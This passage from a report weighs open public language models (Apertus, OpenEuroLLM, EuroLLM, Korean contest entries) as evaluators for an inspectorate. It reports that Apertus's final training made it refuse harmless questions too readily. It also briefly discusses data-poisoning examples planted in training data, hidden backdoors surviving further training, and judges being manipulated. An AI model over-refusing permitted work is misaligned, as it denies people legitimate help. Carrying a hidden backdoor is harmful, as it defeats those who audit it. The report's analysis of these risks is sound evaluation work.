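Upgrading the large model therefore took about 13% of the computing used for the original. This matters for an inspectorate, which would have to update its evaluator every year or two.

Electricity is a minor part of the cost. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 0.7 kilowatts, six million GPU-hours use 4.2 million kilowatt-hours. At 0.15 francs per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the large model costs about 630,000 francs. Renting the chips for that long would cost $12 million even at $2 an hour.

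### What a supercomputing centre had to learn

Supercomputers normally run many jobs at once, but pretraining is a single job that occupies thousands of chips for months. The chips must stay synchronized, so one slow or broken part holds up all the others. Coles and colleagues conclude that stability and speed depended more on how drivers, memory, network and storage interacted than on the design of the model.

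Faults that are rare on a small machine can become likely on a large one. In a later stage of training, software assigned network ports at random, and two programs on the same node sometimes got the same port. The chance of this was about 0.6% at small scale. If it is 0.6% for each node, the chance of at least one collision among 256 nodes is 1 − 0.994²⁵⁶, or about 79%, close to the 78% that the engineers report. Long runs were impractical until they fixed the problem.

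Storage caused the most persistent problems. The training text, already converted into tokens, filled 63 terabytes in about 2,800 files. Thousands of processes read those files at once from disks that other researchers were also using, and training speed varied widely between runs. CSCS moved the text to faster flash storage and kept the slower disks for large files that the job wrote sequentially. Some of the problems returned when the team turned to the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model processed text faster, so it put more load on storage even though it ran on fewer nodes.

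The engineers traced one network slowdown to small control messages queued behind bulk data. They worked with the manufacturers to put those messages in a different traffic class. They also changed the training software to combine many small exchanges between chips into fewer large ones, because each exchange adds a fixed delay. With these changes, the system kept about 80% of ideal efficiency at 4,096 chips.

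Some node crashes came from a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The person who found the bug had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel that had passed testing for Alps still lacked it, so CSCS patched Nvidia's driver to work around the problem. Another defect let the operating system fill the GPUs' memory with copies of recently read files, so CSCS would not start a job on any node where less than 90% of GPU memory was available.

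Since failures were bound to happen, the job saved a full copy of its state, called a checkpoint, every 250 steps. At full scale that is about every 24 minutes. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes the work done since the last checkpoint. The team used a standard formula to balance the two:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time lost to one save × average time between failures)

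For example, if each save takes 20 seconds and something breaks every 14 hours, the best interval between saves is about 24 minutes. The scheduler also notified the job shortly before its time limit so that it could save once more and let the next job in the chain take over.

No formula accounted for the storm that interrupted the centre's lake-water cooling, or for the rival project that needed the machine for a supercomputing prize. Engineers from Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built Alps, helped throughout, and several co-authored the paper. An inspectorate could hardly keep such expertise on staff, so its realistic option is to use a centre that has already handled a training run like this one. There are more such centres than there were in 2024.

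The team made mistakes in the upgrade despite its experience. Xu and colleagues report that they discarded the first run of the 8-billion-parameter model and started over. They had set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) too high. The training text was also missing its best English, mathematics and code, because the files were scattered across people's personal directories with no master list, and the launch scripts found only some of them. Later, automatic clean-up rules on the cluster deleted parts of the corpus, which the team could regenerate from its preparation scripts. An inspectorate would need a master list from the first day to avoid gaps in its record of where its data came from.

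### The data rules, step by step

The developers wanted the model to comply with Swiss and EU law, so they used only openly available data and permissively licensed code, and then applied several filters.

The most unusual filter concerns consent. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers what they may collect, and many have used it to refuse AI crawlers. Older web archives contain pages collected before those refusals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ranked websites by how much text they contributed and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. They fetched the robots.txt file of each of these sites that was still online in January 2025. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they removed that site's pages from the entire archive, back to 2013. If they found no file, they treated the text as usable. Internet providers at one point raised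 the alarm because large-scale crawling from CSCS, some of it to collect these files, looked like a cyberattack.

Software then searched the text for personal data in the form of email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced each with a neutral marker. This method catches only data with a recognisable format, so it would not remove a sentence about a named person's illness. The team did not use it on mathematics and code, where too many harmless strings look like personal data. Separate classifiers scored documents in nine languages for toxic content, and the team dropped the worst 5% in each language.

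The last safeguard is in the training itself. A model that sees the same passage many times may learn to recite it, which creates problems with both copyright and privacy. Ordinary pretraining scores the model on its prediction of every token. Apertus used a variant called the Goldfish loss, which leaves out about one token in fifty:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability that the model gave it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if training skips it, and |G| is the number that count. A hash of the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones to skip, so a passage that appears on a hundred websites has the same gaps every time. The model never learns what belongs in those gaps, so if it later begins to reproduce the passage, it has to guess at each one and tends to diverge from the original.

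To test this, the developers planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training text, some once and others up to 128 times. The method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages repeated 128 times.

The developers also added a small set of synthetic examples to the pretraining text for research on data poisoning. These are less welcome to an inspectorate, but the developers disclosed and published them, so anyone who builds on Apertus can look for their effects. The developer of an open-weight model could add similar examples without disclosing them.

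### What the rules cost in capability

Honouring opt-outs removed only about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the Goldfish loss did little harm to benchmark scores. A stricter consent rule could have removed far more data. For one large collection of web images in version 1.5, excluding sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of the collection, whereas keeping only the sites in the team's robots.txt database would have removed 96%.

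Users of Apertus think the rules limit its performance. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that truly open models must do without some data and that this affects their general capabilities. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus extensively, described the effect as a slight gap in quality.

"Slight" seems about right, because Apertus trails its competitors by much more than missing web pages could explain. The large model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 27.8% to 52.9% between the two versions with the rules on consent and licences still in place. K2-V2, another fully open model with 70 billion parameters, scores 72.4%. The learning rate is a more likely cause. The developers came to believe they had set it too low for the large model in 2025, when a tight schedule left no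 time to test alternatives at full scale. A body that can afford only one large run cannot easily correct such a mistake.

However, much of what version 1.5 learned after pretraining came from other companies' models, whose developers mostly don't disclose their training data. Version 1.5 may therefore have gained some of the benefit of the excluded material indirectly.

### Teachers from elsewhere

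After pretraining, Apertus 1.5's developers trained it on about 3.7 million text examples, along with images and audio. They generated worked solutions with the Chinese models Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax, and with Google's Gemma. In a later stage, Apertus wrote 8 or 12 answers to each question, a Qwen model scored them, and the training pushed Apertus towards the best answer and away from the worst. Chinese and American models therefore shaped much of how this Swiss model responds, which is normal for a chatbot but again raises the problem of inherited bias for an evaluator.

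A short final stage of the 8-billion-parameter model's training suggests that an inspectorate could avoid some of this at little cost. The developers have published a charter for how Apertus should behave. In this stage, Apertus answered a question, and a judge compared the answer with the charter and suggested improvements. The software then calculated how likely Apertus would have been to choose each word if it had seen those suggestions, and trained it to move toward those probabilities without seeing them. The model's score for following the charter rose from 56.8% to 66.7%.

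The judge was again a Qwen model, but Xu and colleagues also tried letting Apertus criticise its own answers. That version followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%. They rejected it because it did about 3% worse on mathematics, a loss that an inspectorate might gladly accept for a cleaner training record.

The stage took two hours on 32 nodes, or 256 GPU-hours. If a charter of general values can be taught with so little compute, a manual of scoring rules probably can be too. The 70-billion-parameter model was released without this stage because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. The developers later traced the problem to a configuration error. After they fixed it, the stage did no harm but brought only a small gain.

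### How good it is

Xu and colleagues tested both versions of the large model alongside other open models, with the optional step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. The table below gives the scores as percentages. MMLU-Pro contains hard multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. IFEval measures whether answers follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

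| Benchmark | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| GPQA | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| IFEval | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| MATH | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 92.0 |

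OLMo is fully open and the last three are open-weight. Meta released Llama 3.3, which is the same size as Apertus, in December 2024, nine months before Apertus 1.0. At launch, Apertus trailed Llama by 26 points on MMLU-Pro and 30 on GPQA, and version 1.5 is still behind on every row. The newer Qwen and Gemma models are less than half the size of Apertus and lead it by more than Llama does.

The GPQA score is the most worrying for an evaluator. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25%, and the large model gets 32.1%. With reasoning mode on, its score falls slightly to 30.1%. Reasoning improves its mathematics, but it still gets only 21.7% on AIME 2025, a hard contest for American school students, against 78.8% for OLMo's reasoning version.

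Apertus 1.5 compares best with the open-weight models at following instructions. It has almost caught up with them on IFEval, where its 8-billion-parameter version scores 87.1%, higher than every other model of its class that the developers tested. It is also relatively strong outside English. The small model trails Qwen's equivalent by an average of 13 points on knowledge tests in English, but by an average of only two or three on the multilingual and cultural tests.

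These comparisons exclude closed frontier models, where the gap is presumably wider. Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at Artificialy, estimated that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it was released.

Customers' experience broadly agrees with the benchmarks. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation, particularly of sensitive documents, and the canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative papers. Binaghi finds that it has improved considerably at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task of several steps by itself, but is still weaker than other open-weight models. Liip, a Zurich agency, tried it in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers and was more likely to state that it lacked information. But it lagged on Liip's most important criterion, faithfulness,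 which is the extent to which the sources support every part of an answer. The agency has not yet used Apertus for clients.

The developers reply that they never set out to match the frontier. Lavrovsky told Swissinfo that Apertus was not designed to rival ChatGPT and is a foundation for others to adapt. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". This is a fair defence of Apertus, and by Lavrovsky's count others have made more than a hundred derivative models. It is less reassuring for an inspectorate, which would have to test frontier models whether or not it wanted to compete with them.

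Version 2.0, due in 2027, has already affected version 1.5. In 2026 the team halved the planned training of the large 1.5 model to free chips for the next pretraining project. This is partly why the large model handles images and sound hardly better than the small one does. If 2.0 is trained from scratch, it will arrive about two years after the first model, at the slow end of Andersson Sundén and colleagues' 6-to-24-month cycle.

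### Which evaluator jobs it could do now

Apertus could score answers against known solutions, and the 8-billion-parameter version is large enough for that. After some fine-tuning, it could also very likely tell refusals from answers in many languages. But the last stages of training made both sizes of the model much more likely to refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and a judge has to read a lot of unpleasant material without refusing. The developers published the model after each stage, so an inspectorate could start from an earlier copy.

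The large model barely beats guessing on graduate-level science, so it will miss too many subtle mistakes when judging expert content. It still scores 56.9% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so it has some knowledge of these subjects. Even when the judge has experts' scoring criteria to guide it, Liip's experience suggests checking that the evidence it cites supports its score.

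Apertus 1.5 is not fit to be an auditor. An auditor has to hold long conversations, and only about 30,000 of the model's 3.7 million text examples were conversations of three or more turns. The developers also left tool use out of the trial-and-error stage of training because the servers that hosted the tools could not handle the load, and the released models cannot yet call a tool in the middle of their reasoning. Apertus would struggle nearly as much to write new tests. It fails 30% of HumanEval's short exercises, so it is a poor choice for planting subtle flaws in longer programs.

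Apertus is best suited to reading companies' records. The work is multilingual and confidential, the same reasons Ticino chose Apertus, and a human checks whatever the model flags. Bajour, a news site in Basel, already uses it similarly, to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. The small model also needs little compute. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, processing a billion tokens of logs takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even at a third of the speed per chip that Alps reached in training, a single chip would finish in about two days. The inspectorate would still have to train the model to resist manipulation, then hire people to try to fool it.

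## OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM: models built by many countries together

Two universities in one country built Apertus and trained it on one machine. An inspectorate would more likely get its evaluator from a group of states that each supply money, staff or computing time and want a say in the result. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium of 20 partners, works much like that. It released its first model, Prelude 9B, in December 2026. EuroLLM, a separate and smaller group, had released a 22-billion-parameter model a year earlier.

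OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM follow BLOOM, the first large language model that people from many countries built together. More than a thousand researchers, mostly volunteers, designed it in a collaboration called BigScience, and France gave them time on a public supercomputer, Jean Zay. The model trained there on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for about three and a half months in 2022. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and handled 46 languages, but in English it only roughly matched OpenAI's two-year-old GPT-3 and trailed newer models. This was partly because it was trained on only 366 billion tokens, about two per parameter. Weeks after the run began, researchers at DeepMind showed that around 20 tokens per parameter makes better use of the same computing. A collaboration that gets one big run has to settle its design early, and BLOOM's developers could hardly start again.

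### OpenEuroLLM's first two years

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 and runs for three years. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and AMD Silo AI, owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. The other partners include universities, research institutes, supercomputing centres and companies such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn. The budget is €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*, and the EU's Digital Europe Programme pays €20.6 million of it, or 55%. Split evenly, the budget would give each partner about €620,000 a year, enough for perhaps six or seven researchers.

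The project gets supercomputer time separately, mostly through grants from EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and European countries buy and run supercomputers. In December 2025 EuroHPC granted it over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). At $2 an hour, renting that much time would cost about $20 million, roughly as much as the EU's cash contribution. But three months later, in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Hajič named "securing more compute for creating the final models" as a significant remaining challenge.

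OpenEuroLLM's official schedule, *OELLM's Deliverables*, called for the first models by 31 July 2026. *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Prelude came out on 3 December. The release was four months late and incomplete. Prelude is only a base model, and a version that follows instructions was still a few weeks away. Work on a 32-billion-parameter model had just started. The final models are due on 31 January 2028.

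A four-month delay is modest for a project of this kind. In the meantime, the partners released many small models for comparing languages and data mixtures, built a shared catalogue of training data, and helped make a web dataset whose licences permit reuse. But an inspectorate that needed a working judge by a certain date would have had nothing usable from the consortium for almost two years.

The openness of the release would suit an inspectorate very well. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the consortium published the parameters, code, settings and training logs, along with copies of the model from different points in training. It has published the data for the main phase and is still preparing the data for the last one. The training configuration saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, and each step covered about 8.39 million tokens. With two consecutive checkpoints and the data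 between them, a suspicious state could repeat that stretch of training and see whether it arrived at nearly the same parameters. The calculation for one stretch is

6 × 9.1 billion × 2,400 × 8.39 million ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is 0.2% of the whole run. An A100 chip would need about 2,400 hours at a sustained 125 trillion useful operations per second, a fairly good rate for that chip, so 100 of them could do the check in a day. The result would not match exactly, because large parallel calculations round numbers slightly differently each time, and a check of randomly chosen stretches could miss tampering elsewhere. But a state could run the check without trusting the consortium, provided the partners published every checkpoint it asked for.

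Prelude also has no refusal behaviour, because its developers have not yet trained any into it. Apertus's final training made it refuse too readily, which would be a problem in a judge. Prelude accepts up to 256,000 tokens at once, enough for a long transcript. But its developers warn against using it for high-stakes decisions, and accusing a state of breaking a treaty is one. An inspectorate would have to do all the fine-tuning and testing itself.

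### One project, four machines

Each main pretraining run uses only one of the four supercomputers, because the chips must constantly exchange results and links between cities are much slower than the network inside a machine. Methods exist for training across distant sites with fewer exchanges, but they complicate a job that is already fragile on a single machine. OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude entirely on Leonardo, with 1,024 chips in 256 nodes. The partners can split the other work between machines, such as preparing data, training small trial models and testing.

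Even that takes a lot of preparation, because the machines differ. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) compares three of them. Jupiter has Nvidia's Hopper chips, Leonardo has the older A100s, and LUMI has chips from AMD, which need different low-level software. Each LUMI chip also appears to programs as two separate devices. Code that runs well on one machine may therefore run slowly on another, or not at all, until someone adapts it. OpenEuroLLM's pretraining software combines three earlier tools. The partners have also copied their datasets to LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, so teams do not each have to download and store their own.

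The headline figure of 10 million GPU-hours is hard to interpret because the machines use different chips. A LUMI chip is rated at about 39% of the speed of one of Jupiter's, and an A100 at about a third. If all the hours were on Hopper chips running at the speed Meta got with Llama 3.1 405B, the grant would cover about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they were all on A100s at the rate assumed above, it would cover 4.5 × 10²⁴. The grant is therefore between about two-thirds and twice the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the larger Apertus model, and some of it has to go to experiments and failed runs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and should fit. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would not, so Hajič's complaint is understandable.

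OpenEuroLLM had a good reason to accept the extra work. Its first-year report describes software that runs on several clusters as essential to avoid depending on just one. An inspectorate would have an even stronger reason, because the country hosting its only machine could switch that machine off during a dispute. The cheapest protection is probably to train on one machine at a time and keep the data, code and recent checkpoints ready to run on a second machine in another country.

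Creating data is much easier to divide than pretraining, because one machine can translate documents into Estonian without waiting for another to finish the Greek. OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM worked together on creating data. Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025) reports that they secured 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo to generate synthetic text in 40 European languages. According to the project's own description in EuroHPC JU's *MultiSynt*, such text can cut the computing needed to reach a baseline level of performance by 75%. The paperwork was harder to divide. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), the paper on the translated part of the dataset, acknowledges computing time from four separate awards and money from six research grants, each presumably with its own application and reports.

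### EuroLLM's smaller team

EuroLLM is a consortium too. utter-project's *Model Card for EuroLLM-22B* lists ten organisations as developers, including the universities of Lisbon, Edinburgh, Paris-Saclay and Amsterdam and the Lisbon translation company Unbabel. But the technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (Ramos, Alves and colleagues, 2026), has only 18 authors. Most of them already knew each other's work well, since eleven had been in the 13-person team behind Tower, a translation model that Unbabel and its academic partners began in mid-2023.

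Tower was a cheaper project. The team took an existing open model, continued its pretraining on 20 billion tokens of multilingual text, and fine-tuned it for translation. *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe* (Martins, 2025), a talk by EuroLLM's leader at that year's EuroHPC summit, reports that Tower won 8 of 11 language pairs in human evaluation at a 2024 competition, ahead of GPT-4 and Google Translate. The group then started EuroLLM to see whether it could build the base model itself. An inspectorate could sensibly follow the same order. It would have a useful judge early on, and its staff would learn how to prepare data and measure results before using millions of GPU-hours.

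The team trained EuroLLM in three sizes (1.7, 9 and 22 billion parameters) on MareNostrum 5, with a grant of 1.68 million GPU-hours. For the largest model, it used 400 Nvidia H100 chips and about 4 trillion tokens in 35 languages. Software scored each non-English web page from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and the team sorted the pages into three tiers. It trained the model on the weakest tier first, over 3.6 trillion tokens, and on the better tiers at the end, as the adjustments to the parameters grew smaller. The team also used sentence pairs from dozens of public collections, including European Parliament debates and UN documents, to teach the model to translate.

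By the compute rule, the three models together needed about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 4 trillion tokens for each. At Meta's speed, that would take around 560,000 GPU-hours, a third of the grant. If the team used the whole grant, the rest would have gone on trial runs, repeated work and slower running. An inspectorate should therefore ask for about three times the GPU-hours it calculates this way.

Martins reported several irritations but no serious trouble. Communication between nodes failed in large jobs. Queues were sometimes long, and the machine's time limits forced frequent restarts. The wait for grants was the worst problem, because peer review could take six months. Martins proposed that EuroHPC automatically renew grants for projects that produce results. Martins also recommended using supercomputers only for training and renting commercial cloud computing to run the finished models.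 An inspectorate could follow that advice for routine scoring, though it would not want a cloud company to hold a competitor's confidential logs.

### How EuroLLM-22B performs

Ramos and colleagues tested the instruction-following version of EuroLLM-22B against other models, all without step-by-step reasoning. Their set-up differs from the Swiss team's, so the Apertus scores do not match those given earlier. The last row is a quality score from 0 to 100 for translation in the EU's official languages, and the other rows are percentages.

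| Benchmark | EuroLLM-22B | Apertus 1.0 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 50.8 | 41.9 | 66.5 | 74.1 |
| GPQA | 26.8 | 21.4 | 36.0 | 54.7 |
| IFEval | 67.2 | 61.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |
| HumanEval | 53.9 | 44.5 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| FLORES (translation) | 88.9 | 85.1 | 80.1 | 86.0 |

EuroLLM-22B beats the original Apertus on every row with less than a tenth of the pretraining compute. Most of that advantage seems to come from fine-tuning, since Apertus, the larger model, was ahead before it. When the EuroLLM team switched to a better fine-tuning recipe, starting from a similar base model, the MMLU-Pro score rose from 43.0 to 50.8 and the HumanEval score from 43.1 to 53.9. This is encouraging for an inspectorate because fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining. Apertus has probably regained the lead with version 1.5, which also improved its later training.

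EuroLLM-22B matches the best open models in the comparison on two of the three translation tests. On the third and newest, WMT25, it scores 80.9 against 83.9 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and it is far behind Gemma in general knowledge and programming. A small public team can evidently come close to the big companies on one task if it chooses its data and tests for that task. It would be rash to expect the same result for judging, because expertly scored AI behaviour is much scarcer than careful translations, which people have been publishing for centuries. EuroLLM-22B also scores barely above chance on GPQA, so it is no better suited than Apertus to judging expert science.

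The team did not use EuroLLM as a judge. To score the answers in these tests, it gave the question, the model's reply and the correct answer to three other models, two American (from Nvidia and OpenAI) and one Chinese (from Alibaba), and averaged their scores. This was the easiest kind of judging, because the correct answer was supplied, and the smallest of the three judges had 49 billion parameters. A Qwen model also scored the synthetic mathematics in the pretraining data, and the fine-tuning examples included answers from DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. This matters little for a translation model, but an evaluator made the same way would inherit bias, as one based on Apertus would, and its makers would also depend on American and Chinese companies' models to check whether it worked.

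### Why EuroLLM was faster

It is tempting to blame OpenEuroLLM's slower output on its 20 partners. The models themselves suggest a more complicated explanation.

| | EuroLLM-22B | Prelude 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2025 | December 2026 |
| Parameters | 22.6 billion | 9.1 billion |
| Training tokens | 4 trillion | 10 trillion |
| FLOP, by the compute rule | 5.4 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ |
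| Chips | 400 H100s | 1,024 A100s |
| Instruction-following version | At release | Due within weeks |

The two training runs used almost exactly the same amount of computing. OpenEuroLLM trained a smaller model on more text, which makes the model cheaper to run. Prelude's smaller size therefore doesn't make it a lesser piece of work, but why it came a year later still needs explaining.

Part of the answer is that EuroLLM started earlier. Its main EuroHPC grant number indicates a 2023 call, so about two years passed between the application and the 22-billion-parameter model. OpenEuroLLM took 22 months from its start to Prelude. But EuroLLM had already finished two smaller models by March 2025, so it was still faster.

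Computing time explains more. OpenEuroLLM had plenty of money for salaries, but in its first ten months the main grant it could use for its own models was 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI, announced in May 2025 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). At LUMI's rated speed, that was equivalent to fewer than 600,000 H100 hours, about a third of EuroLLM's grant. The 10 million hours arrived in December 2025, and Prelude followed within a year. But a large computing grant doesn't guarantee success either. The German-Swedish project EuroLingua-GPT received 8.8 million H100 hours on MareNostrum 5 in 2024, according to idw, five times as many as EuroLLM. Ramos and colleagues did not include any of its models among the European ones they compared with theirs, which weakly suggests that the project lacked something else more than computing time.

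OpenEuroLLM also had broader goals than EuroLLM, which aimed to build a good model for European languages. OpenEuroLLM promised a family of models, a data catalogue, tests in every official EU language, compliance with the EU's AI Act and a full public record of the work. Some of this takes time away from training, though an inspectorate would want most of it.

Governance probably had a real but smaller effect. OpenEuroLLM's partners had experience (AI Sweden, for instance, had worked on EuroLingua-GPT), but they came from separate groups with their own code and habits, and had to agree on common tools before they could train anything large. Hajič called building a model in a large consortium "a challenging task" and credited "especially the core partners" for meeting the first year's goals. EuroLLM already had a core team when its consortium formed. Two projects are too few to separate these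 causes properly, especially as they shared some of their data work. Still, the states behind an inspectorate could avoid most of OpenEuroLLM's delay by securing one machine before hiring anybody and putting a single experienced team in charge of the training run. The other members could contribute data and languages and, most importantly, test the result, a job they should not leave to the builders.

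### Bigger machines, and a bigger model

EuroLLM's next grant is for 2 million GPU-hours on Jupiter from 2026, more than it had for its first three models combined. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B* explains that the team will use these hours to add speech, images and video. Those additions would help an evaluator test models that process images and sound, but will not by themselves make EuroLLM better at science or programming.

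Germany's economics ministry funds another European open-model project, SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models for European Intelligence), which also supported the shared translation dataset. The largest model OpenEuroLLM has begun is still the one with 32 billion parameters. Training that model on 10 trillion tokens would take about a nineteenth of the computing Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

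European governments have so far been more willing to share the cost of machines than of models. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that EuroHPC and six countries had ordered LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer for Finland. The price is ten times OpenEuroLLM's entire budget. Bull, a French state-owned company, will build the machine, but the AI chips will come from AMD, so the project will still depend on an American supplier.

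## South Korea's national model contest: deciding whether a model is its builder's own

An inspectorate that calls its evaluator its own will have to decide what that means, then show it to governments that have reasons to doubt it. South Korea's science ministry had to decide what makes a model its builder's own in January 2026, when it ruled on the entries in a contest for a national language model. It disqualified the internet company Naver for reusing parameters that somebody else had trained, although Naver's model had scored well enough to advance.

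### Five teams on the government's chips

Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that the government launched the contest in June 2025 and wanted a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five consortia, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage, and supplied them with leased GPUs and data. Digital Today reported that the ministry originally planned to evaluate the teams every six months and have two left by December 2026.

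Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) is the most useful published account of what a team could do with this help. Upstage had 480 Nvidia B200 chips and about three months to pretrain Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. By the compute rule, training on 19.7 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of what the larger Apertus model needed. At the 7,200 tokens per second per chip that Upstage eventually reached, the run would take 66 days, so the reported figures are consistent with the three-month deadline.

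In the first round, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100 and the opinions of 49 expert users for 25. The other 35 came from ten outside specialists, who read each team's technical report and training logs and judged, among other things, whether the model was original. Digital Today reported that the ministry's call for entries had defined an independent model as a domestic one whose builders did everything from design to pretraining, as opposed to a fine-tuned foreign model. Koreans involved in the contest usually call this "from scratch". At its narrowest, the phrase means that the developers set every parameter to a random number and then trained the model themselves. But developers routinely borrow designs, code, data and finished components from each other, and the definition did not fully settle which of these a team could use.

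### Three accusations

On 1 January 2026, two days after the teams presented their models, Ko Seok-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, his evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, scaling factors that keep the numbers passing through the network within a manageable range.

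Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is a poor way to compare lists whose numbers are all positive and close together. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives the Pearson correlation, which here is −1. LayerNorm parameters are mostly positive and often close together, so almost any two models will look alike by Ko's measure.

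Upstage made this point the next day in a public session that it streamed on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, compared the accusation to opening two English dictionaries and finding their contents similar, and said LayerNorm makes up only about 0.0004% of the model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking further. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a reanalysis by his company, Sionic AI, found a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar Open and GLM, compared with about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT-3, which is a fine-tuned version of GLM. Sionic AI still cautions that LayerNorm alone cannot show whether one model derives from another.

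Upstage also disclosed its training record, which is potentially much better evidence than either statistic. A model with random parameters gives each of the 196,608 tokens in Solar Open's vocabulary roughly the same chance of coming next. Its loss, the prediction error that training reduces, should therefore start near ln(196,608), or about 12.2. A copied model already predicts text fairly well, so its loss would normally start far lower. But a dishonest developer could fabricate the record.

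SK Telecom faced a milder complaint, that its model A.X K1 partly resembled one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. SK Telecom replied that the resemblance was in the code for running the model and had nothing to do with training.

The accusation against Naver was harder to dismiss. Its HyperCLOVA X 32B Think used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to turn pictures into numbers the language model could process. Naver acknowledged this but said it had built the core of the model from scratch, had chosen a proven outside encoder for compatibility and efficiency, and had vision technology of its own.

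### The ruling

The ministry announced its decision on 15 January. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said teams could use open-source components but had to clear the parameters completely and retrain them on data they had obtained themselves. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that Ryu found Naver had used the parameters as they were. Naver had argued that the encoder was a minor part of its entry, but it gave this explanation after the evaluation had begun, and the ministry did not take it into account.

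The experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited other people's work. The ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming but let both teams advance because they had designed and trained their models themselves. NC AI was eliminated because of its benchmark results. Naver accepted the decision and declined to re-enter, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

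It is not entirely clear what Naver did wrong. In the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Ryu objected that the borrowed parameters were "frozen", meaning Naver had not updated them in training. Yet *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), Naver's technical report on the model the press was discussing, states that the vision encoder remained unfrozen throughout. Ryu also mentioned an audio encoder, so he may have meant Naver's main entry, a smaller model that also handles sound.

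The discrepancy matters because the two objections imply different rules. If the problem is only that the parameters were frozen, a team could satisfy the ministry by training a borrowed component a little further, which would not be enough under a rule that teams must clear the parameters first. An inspectorate would need the second rule, since further training may leave a backdoor intact. The Korean ministry seemed to be heading for a compromise, promising more detailed standards with scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself.

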